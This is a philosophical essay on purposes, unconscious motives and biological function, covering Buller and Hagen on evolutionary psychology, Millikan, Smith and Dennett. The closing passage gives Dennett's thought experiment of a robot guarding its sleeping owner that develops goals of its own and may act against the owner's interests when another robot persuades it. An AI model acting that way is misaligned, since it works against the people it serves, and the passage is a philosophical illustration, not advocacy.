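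Buller accepted that science would discover a great deal about subpersonal processes, including those that underlie motives. But he objected to using evolutionary theory to discover motives in the personal unconscious, and he thought that one of the field's central ideas did this without anyone noticing. Cosmides and Tooby had proposed that people have "Darwinian algorithms", evolved procedures that take in information about a problem and produce behaviour that solves it. Buller objected that people don't act on information without a matching desire. A man who knows where to find the best bread in town won't go there if he doesn't want bread. Similarly, an algorithm that identifies which men have good genes will affect whom a woman sleeps with only if she also wants good genes. Since women don't report wanting this, the desire would have to be unconscious.

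Hagen answers that the algorithm would compare how symmetrical men's bodies are, not identify good genes. The woman would experience the result as finding one man more attractive than another, and she wants an attractive man. Buller is right that the information and the desire have to match, but here they match without anyone wanting good genes. Good genes are needed only to explain why selection favoured the preference. Hagen's argument is stronger, and it uses Buller's own distinction between subpersonal processes, such as the comparison of bodies, and personal ones, such as the attraction.

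### Two meanings of "in order to"

Buller thought ordinary language was a source of the confusion. We use the phrase "in order to" for both motives and adaptations, but with different meanings.

If Sue went to the freezer in order to get ice cream, then one cause of her going was a mental representation of getting ice cream. Biologists also say that a male lion kills a female's cubs in order to make her fertile again. Here "in order to" means that male lions do this now because killing cubs had that effect among their ancestors, and the killers left more offspring as a result. The lion need not have any idea what makes a lioness fertile.

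Buller offers these definitions as rough ones, and the first needs a qualification. The thought of ice cream may also make Sue's mouth water, but her mouth doesn't water in order to get ice cream. A representation of the goal must therefore guide the behaviour towards the goal as well as cause it. This doesn't affect Buller's main point that the functional meaning requires no representation at all.

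The confusion arises because "in order to" also links goals into chains. Suppose the dieter goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, and gets ice cream in order to taste something sweet. Both links are motivational, so he went to the freezer in order to taste something sweet. Someone who has read about evolution then adds that people eat sweet things in order to take in energy. This is true if it describes a function, but it looks like a third motivational link, so it seems to follow that the dieter went to the freezer in order to take in energy. He will deny it, and he has no reason to lie. A reader of Freud may conclude that energy was his unconscious goal.

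This chain of explanations does not show that the dieter has an unconscious goal. The dieter's motives end with the sweet taste, and the last link gives an evolved function instead. Buller found an explicit example of such a mixed chain in Barkow's 1989 book.

This mistake is easier to make because biologists describe organisms as "striving" to survive and reproduce, as if these were goals, while psychologists describe the mind as a set of mechanisms with goals. It can then seem that the mind's goals are survival and reproduction. Buller points out that nobody thinks a liver helps its owner to survive by having survival as its goal. Unlike a liver, a desire does have a goal, but this gives us no reason to think that the goal is reproductive success.

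His remedy is to keep the evolutionary explanations and change how we read them. An example is the statement that Jane wanted sex with her lover around ovulation in order to get better genes for her children. Researchers dispute whether women's desires change over the cycle in this way, but the example assumes they do. Read functionally, the statement means that among Jane's ancestors, women with such desires had more surviving offspring because some of those offspring had fathers with better genes. Jane's own motive is just her desire for her lover.

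Buller thought that every evolutionary explanation that mentions an unconscious motive could survive this treatment. The explanation does survive as an account of the desire's history, but it no longer implies the same things about Jane. If she unconsciously wanted her lover's genes, learning that he'd had a vasectomy should reduce her interest, but it needn't if she just wants him.

### Would a hidden wish for offspring show?

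Buller argued from behaviour as well as language. People are intelligent and fairly good at getting what they want, so if they unconsciously wanted many children by well-chosen mates, they ought to have more of them than they do. Baker and Bellis had suggested that a man who "accidentally" slips out of a condom may be following an unconscious programme for reproduction. Buller asks why this doesn't happen more often, and why women don't forget their pills more often.

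One possible answer is that the mechanisms for pursuing offspring are narrow. They evolved to respond to particular signs in the ancestral world, which did not include contraceptive pills. Buller replied that people also have general intelligence, which could take over when a specialised mechanism kept failing. The wish for offspring could remain unfulfilled only if something hid it from general intelligence, and he saw no reason why selection would favour such a mind.

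Hagen rejects the idea that general intelligence is an adaptation. In his view every adaptation is specialised, even one whose function is to set priorities, such as running from the tiger before eating the fruit. Buller continued to disagree with evolutionary psychologists about this, and in a later Scientific American interview, *Psyching Out Evolutionary Psychology*, he called the idea that the mind consists of separate, specialised organs "deeply problematic".

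His argument doesn't depend on who is right about this, because people find new ways to reach their goals when the old ways fail, however the mind does it. A commuter whose train is cancelled looks up the buses, even though humans didn't evolve to use timetables. A wish for offspring that never led people to look for another way when the usual one failed would be very unlike the other wishes we attribute to them.

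Trivers's theory explains why a motive might be kept out of what a person says, since someone who is unaware of a motive can't give it away. It doesn't explain why the motive would also be kept out of his plans, so it doesn't supply the reason that Buller couldn't find. A man who denies wanting status still pursues it with some skill. A couple with a hidden wish for children should also pursue that wish with some skill, but a couple who reliably use contraception do not.

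The argument does not rule out a weak unconscious wish for a child. Many people would like to learn Italian but never do, and worries about money and sleep might similarly always outweigh such a wish. But a wish that is always outweighed explains nothing the couple does, so it would be of no use to evolutionary writers.

### Jealousy and indifference

Buller proposes that our motives are themselves the strategies that evolved. Selection favoured some desires and emotions over others because of what they led people to do. He illustrates this by comparing two possible reactions to a partner's infidelity.

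Jealous people become very distressed at any sign that a partner may be involved with someone else. The distress moves them to drive off the rival, treat the partner better, or try to make the partner less appealing to others. Indifferent people notice the same signs and do nothing. Other things being equal, jealous people will keep more of their partners, who then continue to help raise their existing children or have more.

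Suppose that in some ancestral population 80 of every 100 jealous people kept their partners while their children were small, compared with 70 of every 100 indifferent people. If children with two parents survived more often, and if they tended to inherit their parents' temperament, jealousy would become more common. It would only have to do better on balance than indifference. Like the blink reflex, it could spread without working every time, and it could spread even though it also leads to fights and drives some partners away.

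Suppose a jealous man is upset that his wife may be seeing someone else and wants it to stop, but isn't thinking about reproduction. We can say that people feel jealousy in order to protect their reproductive interests, as long as we mean only that jealousy spread because it had this effect. Attributing to him an unconscious wish to protect those interests would explain nothing further, because his jealousy already accounts for what he does.

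Hagen makes his best point in reply to this example, when he imagines three men who are angry with their partners. One says that women shouldn't be out at night, another says that his partner had promised to cook dinner, and the third admits that he is jealous of his partner's friendship with another man. Hagen calls these "three different framings of the same damn thing." He says it makes no sense to attribute to the first two men an unconscious desire to increase their fitness, but it may make good sense to attribute unconscious jealousy to them.

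Hagen complains that Buller leaves no room for such cases, because Buller recognises only the motives that common sense attributes to people and the subpersonal workings beneath them. Hagen thinks there are also real feelings between these two levels that people don't recognise or have no name for. Some languages have only two basic colour terms, for black and white, yet experiments show that their speakers can readily distinguish red, green and blue. He thinks emotions are similar. Many societies don't distinguish sadness from depression, for instance, although the difference exists there too.

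The complaint is only partly fair. Buller's own example of the personal unconscious is Pat, who is jealous without knowing it, so Buller plainly knew that such motives were possible. But his paper concludes that human motivation is what common sense takes it to be, which hardly allows for the man who thinks he is angry about dinner.

We can find out that man's motive by looking at when he gets angry. If he is just as angry when his partner misses dinner to visit her sister, his anger is probably about dinner. If he is angry only when she has been out with a male friend, he is probably jealous, whatever he believes. Evolutionary theory might lead someone to ask whether he is jealous, but they would have to look at his behaviour to find out.

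### The Yanomamö infanticides

Jealousy usually serves its function, but in Buller's other main case, a desire defeated the function that explains it. The case puzzled the evolutionists who came across it.

In 1984 Hrdy and Hausfater, in *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide*, remarked that scientists had only recently come to regard infanticide as biologically significant. Daly and Wilson compared the reasons for it in many human societies. According to Buller, they found that when parents killed an infant, doing so would nearly always have raised the parents' own fitness. Parents killed infants who were unlikely to survive, or whom they couldn't feed without risking their chances of raising other children. Sometimes a husband killed a child his wife had conceived with another man.

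Daly and Wilson found one clear exception, among the Yanomamö, who hunt and grow crops in the Amazon forest. The Yanomamö forbade a woman to have sex from the time she knew she was pregnant until she had weaned the child. Some young couples killed their newborn so they could resume sex sooner. Daly and Wilson thought this motive was inconsistent with what evolutionary theory predicts.

Buller thought the couples' behaviour could seem inconsistent only to someone who assumed that people want sex in order to have children. On that assumption, the couples destroyed what they wanted sex for. But if people want sex for its own sake, and the desire evolved because it usually led to children, they can pursue sex at a child's expense without contradiction. Buller argued that a motive, once it exists, can direct behaviour independently of the function it evolved to serve.

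Hagen replied that this misses what puzzled Daly and Wilson. Parents also have a powerful desire to look after their children, and selection should have affected the relative strength of the two desires. Since the infant had already been born, one would expect the parental desire to prevail, and Hagen asks why it did not.

This is a real question that Buller's answer doesn't settle, but it is about the relative strength of two desires the couple actually had. Answering it doesn't require supposing that they also had an unconscious wish for descendants. A few such cases don't refute the evolutionary account either because, as Cosmides and Tooby point out, a trait can spread if it is advantageous on average, even if it sometimes does harm. It is also unclear whether Daly and Wilson made the mistake Buller attributes to them, since they might have been surprised by the outcome without thinking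 that people want sex as a means to having children.

An article in Quillette (2018) quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of another Yanomamö case, in which a woman named Bahimi killed her newborn son. She told Chagnon in tears that she'd had no choice, because she was still breastfeeding an older child, Ariwari, who would have had to share her milk with the baby. An evolutionary explanation would closely match her reason, since a mother who can't feed two infants may leave more descendants if she keeps the older one alive. But Bahimi was talking about Ariwari, not about how many descendants she would have, and there is no sign that she had the evolutionary reason in mind, consciously or otherwise.

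### From a function to a hypothesis

Buller concluded that an evolutionary view reveals only the environment in which the mind evolved, and nothing previously hidden in the mind itself. Hagen thought this was wrong even by Buller's own standards, because the mind's subpersonal workings are hidden and evolutionary reasoning can help to reveal them.

The reasoning would follow Hagen's (2004) description in *The Evolutionary Psychology FAQ*. Scientists can't yet read the brain's functions from its wiring, but they can work out what problems our ancestors faced and then look for mechanisms that would have solved them. People have lived with snakes and spiders for at least 200,000 years but with cars for only about a century, so we might expect them to have evolved an aversion to snakes and spiders but not to cars, although cars now kill far more people. This is only a prediction, and Hagen says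 that whether people have any particular mechanism is an empirical question, but that it is easier to find something if you have some idea of what to look for.

A more surprising example is Symons's hypothesis that the mind unconsciously averages the faces a person has seen and uses the result as a standard of attractiveness. Few people would otherwise have asked what happens to that standard in someone who sees a far wider range of faces than any of our ancestors did. Buller listed a version of this hypothesis among his examples of unconscious goals. But a man who finds a face beautiful isn't looking for the average one, even if Symons is right about how he comes to find it beautiful. The hypothesis is about the subpersonal unconscious, so Buller could have accepted it.

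Psychoanalysts, who study the personal unconscious, can use evolutionary theory in a similar way. An analyst can interpret the same dream in a dozen ways, and clinical experience alone does not show which is right. A theory from outside psychoanalysis could make some interpretations more plausible than others before anyone examines the patient. But it could not show that a patient has a given motive, or even that people have a personal unconscious, which would require another kind of evidence. In 1979, for example, Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of several voices, including the listener's own. Some listeners failed to recognise their own voice, although the electrical response of their skin suggested that they had recognised it unconsciously. This interpretation can be disputed too, because the skin's response might be automatic, like a blink.

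Functions can suggest where to look for motives, but whether they are ever evidence of a motive depends on how strictly we define evidence. If evidence is anything that makes a hypothesis more likely, then a function is sometimes weak evidence of a motive. Someone who had never met a human parent, but knew that human infants die without years of care, could reasonably guess that parents care about their children. But she couldn't work out exactly what motivates the parents, because many different motives would have kept the children alive.

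Eating has the same function in everyone, which is to get energy into the body, but the motives for it vary. A newborn sucks by reflex and has no motive. The dieter eats cake because it tastes good. A marathon runner eats a large plate of pasta the night before a race because she wants the energy, so her aim is the same as the function. We can't tell from the function alone which of these motives, if any, a person has.

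## The view that intentions are one variety of selected purpose

Millikan thinks that the dieter's resolution to lose weight, like his appetite, has its purpose because of selection, so when he eats the cake, one selected purpose prevails over another. She therefore rejects a distinction that both the writers who look for hidden aims and their critics accept. They treat the function of his appetite as a different kind of thing from his resolution, and argue about whether the function reveals anything about his aims.

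### Whether the reflex's purpose is a metaphor

Millikan opposes the natural view that purposes, taken literally, depend on a mind. The patient at the eye clinic means to keep her eye open, but her eyelid has no mind, so a biologist who says that blinking is for keeping out grit seems to be comparing the eyelid to something a person designed, such as a windscreen wiper. The philosopher Fred Dretske expressed part of this view when he wrote that purposeful action, unlike mere behaviour, requires thought that controls the behaviour.

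In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, Millikan replies that anything with a purpose can be related to something that doesn't exist, because purposes can fail. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that only mental states can be related in this way. The patient's intention seems to be an example, because it concerns her eye staying open, which never happens. But a stomach may also fail to digest a meal, and a blink may come too late to keep out the sand, and neither purpose is mental or comes from a mind. Millikan says it begs the question to insist that stomachs and blinks "fail" only by analogy with things people design, because this assumes that natural purposes are not purposes in the full sense.

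Biologists also rely on functions to choose among the many true descriptions of a movement, which counts against the view that purposes are only a metaphor. A mouse running away from a cat may also be running towards London, but a biologist will mention only the cat. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan argues that regularity could not pick out the right description instead. The knee jerk follows very reliable laws, but she doesn't count it as behaviour in the biologist's sense because it has no known function. If purposes were only a figure of speech, biologists should be able to leave them out, and it is hard to see how they would then choose what to record.

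These arguments challenge the common-sense view but don't refute it. Biologists might choose how to describe a movement by its current effects, without considering its history. To show that the reflex and the intention have purposes in the same sense, Millikan has to identify what they share. Her answer in *Varieties of Meaning*, which Trakakis quotes, is that purposes of all kinds "have their origin in adaptation by some form of selection".

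Millikan calls organs and instincts the easy cases. How selection applies to a plan is less obvious. In a later chapter of the book, as Raiskums summarises it, Millikan describes an animal that searches by trial and error for things it could do, and combines what it knows from experience until it envisions a complete path to its goal. She compares this to practical reasoning. The patient might similarly think of holding her eyelid up with a finger, realise that her hand would be in the nurse's way, and ask the nurse to hold the lid instead. She would then have dropped one plan and kept another because of their effects.

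But these are effects the patient expects, and her plan has not yet done anything. The blink reflex exists because earlier blinks did keep things out of eyes. So choosing a plan isn't selection in quite the same sense. Millikan connects the two kinds of selection through derived functions. On this account, the ability to make plans evolved because enough of the resulting plans worked, and the patient's new plan gets its function from that ability. This may be right, but it is more complicated than the claim that reflexes and plans are both products of selection.

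### From reflexes to plans

Millikan supports her view with cases that fall between reflexes and plans. DeLancey's lecture notes list several, including a conditioned blink, the facial expression of an emotion, a greeting, a taste for sweet food and becoming aware of one's own breathing. Each is a problem for some way of distinguishing real purposes from metaphorical ones.

Learning doesn't distinguish real purposes from the others, since a person can learn to blink in response to a reward without having any purpose in mind. Consciousness doesn't distinguish them either. A man breathes to get oxygen, and his breathing still has that purpose when he notices it. A woman may frown in a meeting without knowing it, and her frown shows her colleagues that she is displeased. If one of them mentions it, she becomes aware of the frown, but it already had a purpose. The taste for sweets leads people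 to deliberately do things such as cross the road to a bakery, yet few of them are thinking about energy. People also greet each other deliberately without being able to say what greetings are for.

DeLancey summarises part of the argument by saying that being aware of a purpose does not change it. This seems right, though awareness can lead a person to add another purpose. The man who notices his breathing may start to breathe slowly to calm down. His breathing then has a second purpose, and the first is unchanged. An added purpose can also conflict with the original one, as when a swimmer holds her breath to stay under water.

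The two ends of a gradual series can still differ in important ways. Nobody can say exactly when day becomes night, but noon is different from midnight. Millikan's argument is therefore better read as a challenge. The cases separate features that we tend to treat as one, such as being learned, being conscious and being deliberate. Anyone who thinks that one of these features makes a purpose real has to explain why, and has to accept what follows for the cases that lack it. Someone who chooses consciousness must say that the woman's frown had no real purpose until a colleague mentioned it.

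The most promising distinction is between purposes that a person represents and purposes that she doesn't. Millikan accepts this distinction, but she thinks it concerns how an animal achieves a purpose, and that a purpose can be real without being represented.

Millikan concludes that the purposes we attribute to a whole person are only the purposes of the person's parts and of the ways selection designed those parts to work together. The patient's intention therefore need not be the purpose of any one part of her brain, just as no gear in a clock has the purpose of telling the time, although the clock tells it by means of its gears and their arrangement. Selection shaped different parts for different jobs, so unsurprisingly they sometimes interfere with each other. At the clinic, the patient's reflex interferes with her plan, and on Millikan's view both literally have purposes.

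DeLancey calls this claim radical because it leaves no clear division between the actions in which we exercise free will and processes such as digestion. It is less radical than it sounds, because Millikan's claim is about where purposes come from. We can still distinguish the two, since we can ask the patient for her reasons for coming to the clinic but not for her reasons for digesting food.

### The blink that a smile rewards

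In Millikan's example of a man whose friend smiles when he blinks, his blinking comes to have the purpose of making her smile. It gets this purpose from his learning system, which evolved because repeating rewarded behaviour tended to be useful. Millikan compares this to the mechanism in a chameleon's skin. When the chameleon moves on to a green surface, the mechanism's purpose changes from making the animal look brown to making it look green. The man's learning system can likewise give his blinking different purposes depending on what other people reward.

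Suppose a photographer is taking the man's portrait while his friend stands behind the camera. The man wants his eyes open in the picture, but he keeps blinking. His friend smiles at each blink, and the photographer has to start again. As at the eye clinic, the blink fulfils its function and defeats the man's aim. But here blinking acquired the purpose of making his friend smile through the man's own learning, perhaps only a few weeks ago, rather than through natural selection.

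Millikan denies that the man is unconsciously trying to make her smile, because learning to respond to a stimulus does not in itself produce thought. DeLancey adds that the conditioning is not something we repress. If someone told the man what was happening, he might be surprised, and he might go on blinking anyway. He would not have to confess to anything, as Pat would when admitting to jealousy. He may well want his friend to like him, but on Millikan's account no thought of her smile leads him to blink.

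Millikan's view that every intention has a selected purpose does not imply that every selected purpose is an intention, so it does not support writers who infer hidden aims from functions. She also objects to attributing content to a whole creature when it belongs only to one of its parts, as Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) report in their introduction to *Millikan and Her Critics*.

The exact purpose of the man's blinking is open to doubt. Perhaps the reward is his friend's attention, and the smile is only a sign of it. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan grants that what selection or learning has selected for is often somewhat vague, but she thinks the vagueness stays within narrow limits. This is part of her dispute with the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

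Things change if the man notices the pattern and begins to blink to amuse his friend. If she got tired of it, he could try pulling a face instead, and if someone told him she had gone home, he would have no reason to continue. The purpose of his blinking is still to make her smile, but he now blinks because he has that purpose in mind.

### Purposes carried out by representations

In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan distinguishes "two broad kinds of purposiveness in behavior", biological and intentional, and treats the intentional kind as a form of the biological kind. On her account, an animal has intentional purposes if it achieves its biological purposes by making and using inner representations of its surroundings or its goals.

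Her model for this is the dance of the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a direction that corresponds to the direction of the nectar, so if it rotated its dance, the dance would represent nectar in a different direction. The bees that watch then fly to the place it represents. The dance serves as a map, and getting the bees to the nectar depends on one system that produces the map and another that uses it. The map is not a thought, because it is outside the bees. But if a single animal contained the map and the mechanisms that made and used it, Millikan would say that the animal had primitive thoughts, though not necessarily conscious ones.

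A bee's dance signals to other bees both where the nectar is and where to go. People, by contrast, have beliefs that aren't tied to any particular action, and desires that they have no idea how to satisfy. A man may know that there is a bakery round the corner and not go there, because he doesn't want bread. Because people represent facts and goals separately, they have to combine them by reasoning before they can act, and this is how they form intentions.

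People can also represent that something is not so. Two different bee dances don't contradict each other, since there may be nectar in both places. But a man who thinks the bakery is open can find out that it isn't. Millikan doubts that an animal without this ability could learn any concept not tied directly to action.

Another difference, especially relevant to intentions, is whether an animal can represent its goals in a way that lets it know whether it has reached them. Trakakis explains that an animal could not do this if it had only what Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response to it. DeLancey's example is the Sphex wasp. In the usual story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow and goes in to inspect the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while the wasp is inside, the wasp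 drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and may do this dozens of times. Philosophers have exaggerated the story, since some wasps eventually take the cricket straight in, but it illustrates what an animal would be like if it did not represent what it was trying to achieve.

The patient does represent what she is trying to achieve. When the drop lands on her eyelid, she knows the attempt has failed and asks the nurse for another. The blink reflex does not register that it has kept out medicine rather than grit.

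This also helps to explain a puzzling claim in Penguin's description of *Varieties of Meaning*, that explicit intentions "possess the purposes that they represent". If the nurse predicts that the patient's eye will stay open, the prediction represents the same outcome as the patient's intention, but only the intention has the purpose of bringing it about. The reflex also has a purpose, but it doesn't represent that purpose.

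Millikan's statement that no interesting theoretical line separates the two kinds of purpose is therefore misleading out of context. She draws a line herself, and several later chapters of the same book discuss how animals could have come to cross it. She denies only that the line separates real purposes from unreal ones. Similarly, letters and phone calls differ in ways that matter to anyone who studies communication, but both are real means of communication.

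### Customs and the people who follow them

In the second chapter of *Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan applies the same account to what Dawkins called memes, which are things that spread because people copy them, such as tunes, proverbs, fashions and skills. Dawkins argued that selection does not require genes. Gloria Origgi and Dan Sperber note that he also used computer viruses as an example, and point out that if he is right, words and grammatical forms are excellent examples of memes. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan notes that speakers copy words from the previous generation and from their own earlier speech.

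People can follow a custom without knowing its purpose. Most people who ask "How are you?" don't want a detailed account of the other person's health. Perhaps the custom persists because it lets two people start talking without having to think of a subject. A child can pick it up from her parents knowing only that it is what people say.

Millikan thinks that the general purpose of customs is to help people coordinate. It often matters little which form a custom takes, as long as people share it. A bow would do as well as a handshake. *The Language-Thought Partnership* compares customs to mating displays and danger signals in animals, whose physical forms are also largely arbitrary, although what they do is not. Millikan also doesn't think that people need to be clever or self-sacrificing to coordinate in this way. In *Conventions and belief-desire psychology*, Pierre Jacob quotes her as saying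 that most social cooperation benefits everyone involved, so that there is nothing mysterious about how it evolved.

A custom can still conflict with what a particular person wants. Suppose a man hurrying to catch a train says "How are you?" to a talkative neighbour, who answers at length, so the man misses his train. If the purpose of the phrase is to start conversations, it has served that purpose. But the man was being polite and wasn't trying to start a conversation, even unconsciously.

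DeLancey raises a difficulty about customs that don't seem to do their followers any good, such as reading horoscopes. If the purpose of a meme is whatever causes people to reproduce it, he asks, what purpose could astrology have except being reproduced? And why isn't that the only purpose of every meme? But copying results from a custom's useful or attractive effects, so it isn't one of the effects that explain why the custom is copied. Hearts also exist because they helped to get themselves copied, but they did so by pumping blood, and pumping is their function. Horoscopes might persist because they reassure people or give them something to talk about. If they persist because they play on people's worries, then doing so is their purpose in Millikan's sense, even if their readers would dislike that explanation.

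It is harder to find out which effect explains a custom. Researchers can observe what a blink keeps out of an eye, but the suggestion about "How are you?" is only a guess. Some customs may have no function at all. DeLancey points out that people might pass customs on through a general tendency to conform, whether or not a particular custom is useful. If people wear a kind of collar only because others do, no effect of the collar itself explains why they keep wearing it. The tendency to conform may have a function, but that doesn't mean the collar has one.

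### Smith on proximate and ultimate purposes

Smith finds plausible Millikan's claim that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them both have proper functions. But she denies that intentions are purposeful only because they have such functions. She thinks the proximate purposes of intentions do not reduce to the ultimate purposes of the mechanisms, even if Millikan is right about derived functions.

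The eye clinic example makes this attractive. The patient holds her eye open so that the medicine can get in. This explains her action by what she has in mind now, and it seems a good explanation whatever happened to her ancestors. But to say what the nerves that control her eyelid are for, we have to say what such nerves did in the past.

Smith is right that there are interesting distinctions to draw here, including Millikan's own distinction between biological and intentional purposes. Smith and Millikan disagree about whether an intention could be purposeful if selection played no part.

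The best reply to Smith draws on a lecture by Millikan, although she was not answering Smith. In it, she rejects a rumour that explanations by genes and memes will replace explanations by beliefs and intentions. In her view, an account of how a system works depends logically on an account of what job it was selected for, even if researchers don't always make their discoveries in that order. Hearts exist because they pumped blood, and they pump it by contracting. A heart has one purpose and a way of achieving it, rather than separate ultimate and proximate purposes. Likewise, the patient's intention could do its job through her thoughts about the medicine, while history explains why it has that job.

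The reply has some force, but its comparison with the heart overlooks the fact that a woman trying to get medicine into her eye seems to have a purpose in a way that a contracting muscle doesn't. Smith could say that once we know what the patient represents and how this guides her, we already know her purpose, and that her evolutionary history explains only how she came to be capable of having one. Millikan would answer that we can't take the representation for granted, because something has to make a state of the patient's brain an intention that her eye stay open, and not merely a cause of its staying open. If only a history of selection can do this, the proximate purpose depends on the ultimate one. If the content of an intention has some other source, Smith's objection succeeds.

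*The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (2024) considers a more general version of this worry. Several writers have called it a fallacy to use evolution to explain what happens in an individual. For instance, her doctor's advice, not the evolution of planning, explains why this patient decided to keep her eye open this morning. Millikan can agree, because she uses history to explain what a decision is for, not what prompted it. But the accusation is harder to answer if her theory also has to explain how a particular brain state comes to represent anything.

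### Whose purpose is it?

In 2018, the philosopher Javier González de Prado Salas raised a different objection. He argued that if natural selection creates purposes, they belong to lineages, meaning chains of ancestors and descendants, and not to individual organisms or their traits. But when the patient intends to keep her eye open, the purpose is hers, not her lineage's. If he is right, the objection affects many theories besides Millikan's because, according to González de Prado and Saborido (2023), theories based on selected effects are the most popular account of biological purposes.

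González de Prado Salas's argument depends on how selection responds to success and failure. Suppose someone's blink reflex is too slow and grit damages her eye. Natural selection does not correct her reflex. At most, she has fewer children, and slow reflexes become rarer in later generations. Selection affects whether the chain continues, so he thinks the purpose belongs to the chain.

He anticipates the reply that we often judge a particular thing by its type, as when we judge each murder wrong because murder is wrong. But he points out that people hold the particular murderer responsible, whereas natural selection usually leaves the particular trait that failed as it was. He also quotes the philosopher Philippa Foot's observation that people who talk about the good of a species seem to imagine it as a single organism that may live for millions of years.

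One reply follows from Millikan's definition of a function, on which the diseased heart itself, not its lineage, has the function of pumping and fails to perform it. Similarly, a woman may be a duchess because of what happened in her family centuries ago, but she is the duchess, not her family. González de Prado Salas would say that something must happen to the individual when it fails. This requirement seems too strong, even for intentions. If the patient blinks and the nurse simply gives her another drop, the nurse has failed to do what she intended but has suffered no penalty. She will probably try harder next time, though, and nothing comparable happens to a reflex.

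The conditioned blink suggests another reply, because learning by reward works within a single life. The man who blinks at his friend is the same man whose earlier blinks made her smile, and if she stops smiling, he will gradually stop blinking. The individual who has the purpose is therefore also the one who changes when the behaviour succeeds or fails. González de Prado Salas allows that purposes belong to individuals who last over time, not to momentary stages of them. The example comes from Millikan, who published it more than twenty years before his objection.

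Explaining purposes by earlier reward works better for habits than for intentions. The patient may never have had eye drops before, so no earlier reward can explain what her intention is for. Millikan has to say that the intention gets its function from the patient's general ability to form intentions. Some of that ability comes from the patient's own experience of what works, but she inherited some of it, and to that extent the objection still applies.

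The products of an inherited ability can still be a person's own. People inherit much of their capacity for fear, but the patient's fear of the dropper is her own. However, the patient also inherited her blink reflex, and nobody thinks that keeping out grit was her purpose when she blinked. This is a difficulty for Millikan, who can explain the difference by saying that the patient uses her own representations to carry out what she intends, but not to keep out grit. González de Prado Salas could accept that this is how the patient pursues her purpose and still ask how selection among her ancestors could have made it hers.

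## The view that attributing purposes is a matter of interpretation

At the eye clinic, the patient wants to keep her eye open, but her reflex shuts it. The philosophers discussed so far disagree about which of these purposes is real and what would make a purpose hers. Daniel Dennett doubted that such questions always have an answer. He thought that when we say someone has a purpose, we are interpreting her behaviour, and that the interpretation is right if it predicts and explains what she does better than the alternatives.

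In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett described how such interpretation works. An engineer could predict what an alarm clock will do from its materials and the laws of physics, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. Most of us take the design stance. We assume that the clock will do what its makers designed it to do, so we expect it to ring at the time we set. With a chess computer, it is often easiest to take the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we expect it not to take our knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

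Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it really does have them. A lectern seems to be a counterexample. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett answered that we already knew it wouldn't move and made up the belief and desire to fit.

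Dennett also denied that beliefs are only a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the phone as he ordered 500 shares in General Motors. But the stockbroker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't realise this would be missing something real. How well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though we are free to choose whether to take it.

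### Reasons that nobody thought of

When a predator approaches, some ground-nesting birds act as if they had a broken wing and so lure it away from their chicks. Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, quotes a 1983 article in which Dennett spelled out what such a bird would have to think if she meant to deceive. She would have to realise that the predator will soon find her chicks unless something distracts it, that it will chase her only if it thinks it can catch her, and that it will think so if she seems unable to fly. Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this, and more likely that she sees the predator and feels an urge to do a strange dance.

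The reasoning still explains why the display evolved, since it worked by fooling predators. Dennett called this kind of reasoning a "free-floating rationale", meaning a reason why selection favoured a behaviour or trait, even if no organism has ever thought of it. It is close to a selected function, but it includes the steps that make the effect useful. It can also support predictions. Some moths have wing spots that look like eyes and deceive birds. We shouldn't expect such spots on moths whose predators are bats rather than birds, because a visual trick is little use against an animal with poor sight.

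Benzon accepts the explanation but thinks the term "free-floating rationale" turns an idea into a thing. He thinks the rationale is a concept in the mind of whoever studies the bird, which corresponds to a pattern in how birds, chicks and predators interact. Dennett had compared free-floating rationales to centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were any physicists. If this means only that the pattern existed before anyone described it, Benzon has no reason to disagree.

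### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, used the example of a vending machine to challenge the intuitive view that the bird's rationale is a matter of interpretation but the patient's intention is not. On that view, the patient means to keep her eye open, however anyone else interprets her behaviour.

The machine is in the United States and accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, its coin detector goes into a state that means, loosely speaking, that a quarter has arrived. If someone inserts a worthless metal slug and the detector goes into the same state, it has made a mistake. But it is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and slugs, only because of what its makers and users intend, and not because of anything in the detector itself.

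Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters, so the machine accepts them too. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. The detector's state therefore means something different there, although the detector is physically unchanged.

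According to Dennett, who credits Millikan with the same view, the reason the machine is in Panama determines when the meaning changes. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder picked it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it correctly identifies the first one it accepts. If it got there by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones mean something only after people notice that the machine is useful and start using it.

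Jerry Fodor told Dennett that such examples were irrelevant because machines have only derived intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something. A shopping list is about milk only because someone wrote it to remind herself to buy milk, so its intentionality derives from hers. On Fodor's view, her thought about milk has original intentionality, since it is about milk without anyone having to interpret it or use it that way.

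### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett replied with a thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you build a giant robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so you also design it to compete and form alliances with other robots.

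Over four centuries, the robot will develop goals that you never thought of, some of them perhaps lasting a hundred years. It may even act against your interests, for example if another robot persuades it to put some other cause ahead of protecting you. It will also be able to report its own states and say what it takes them to mean.

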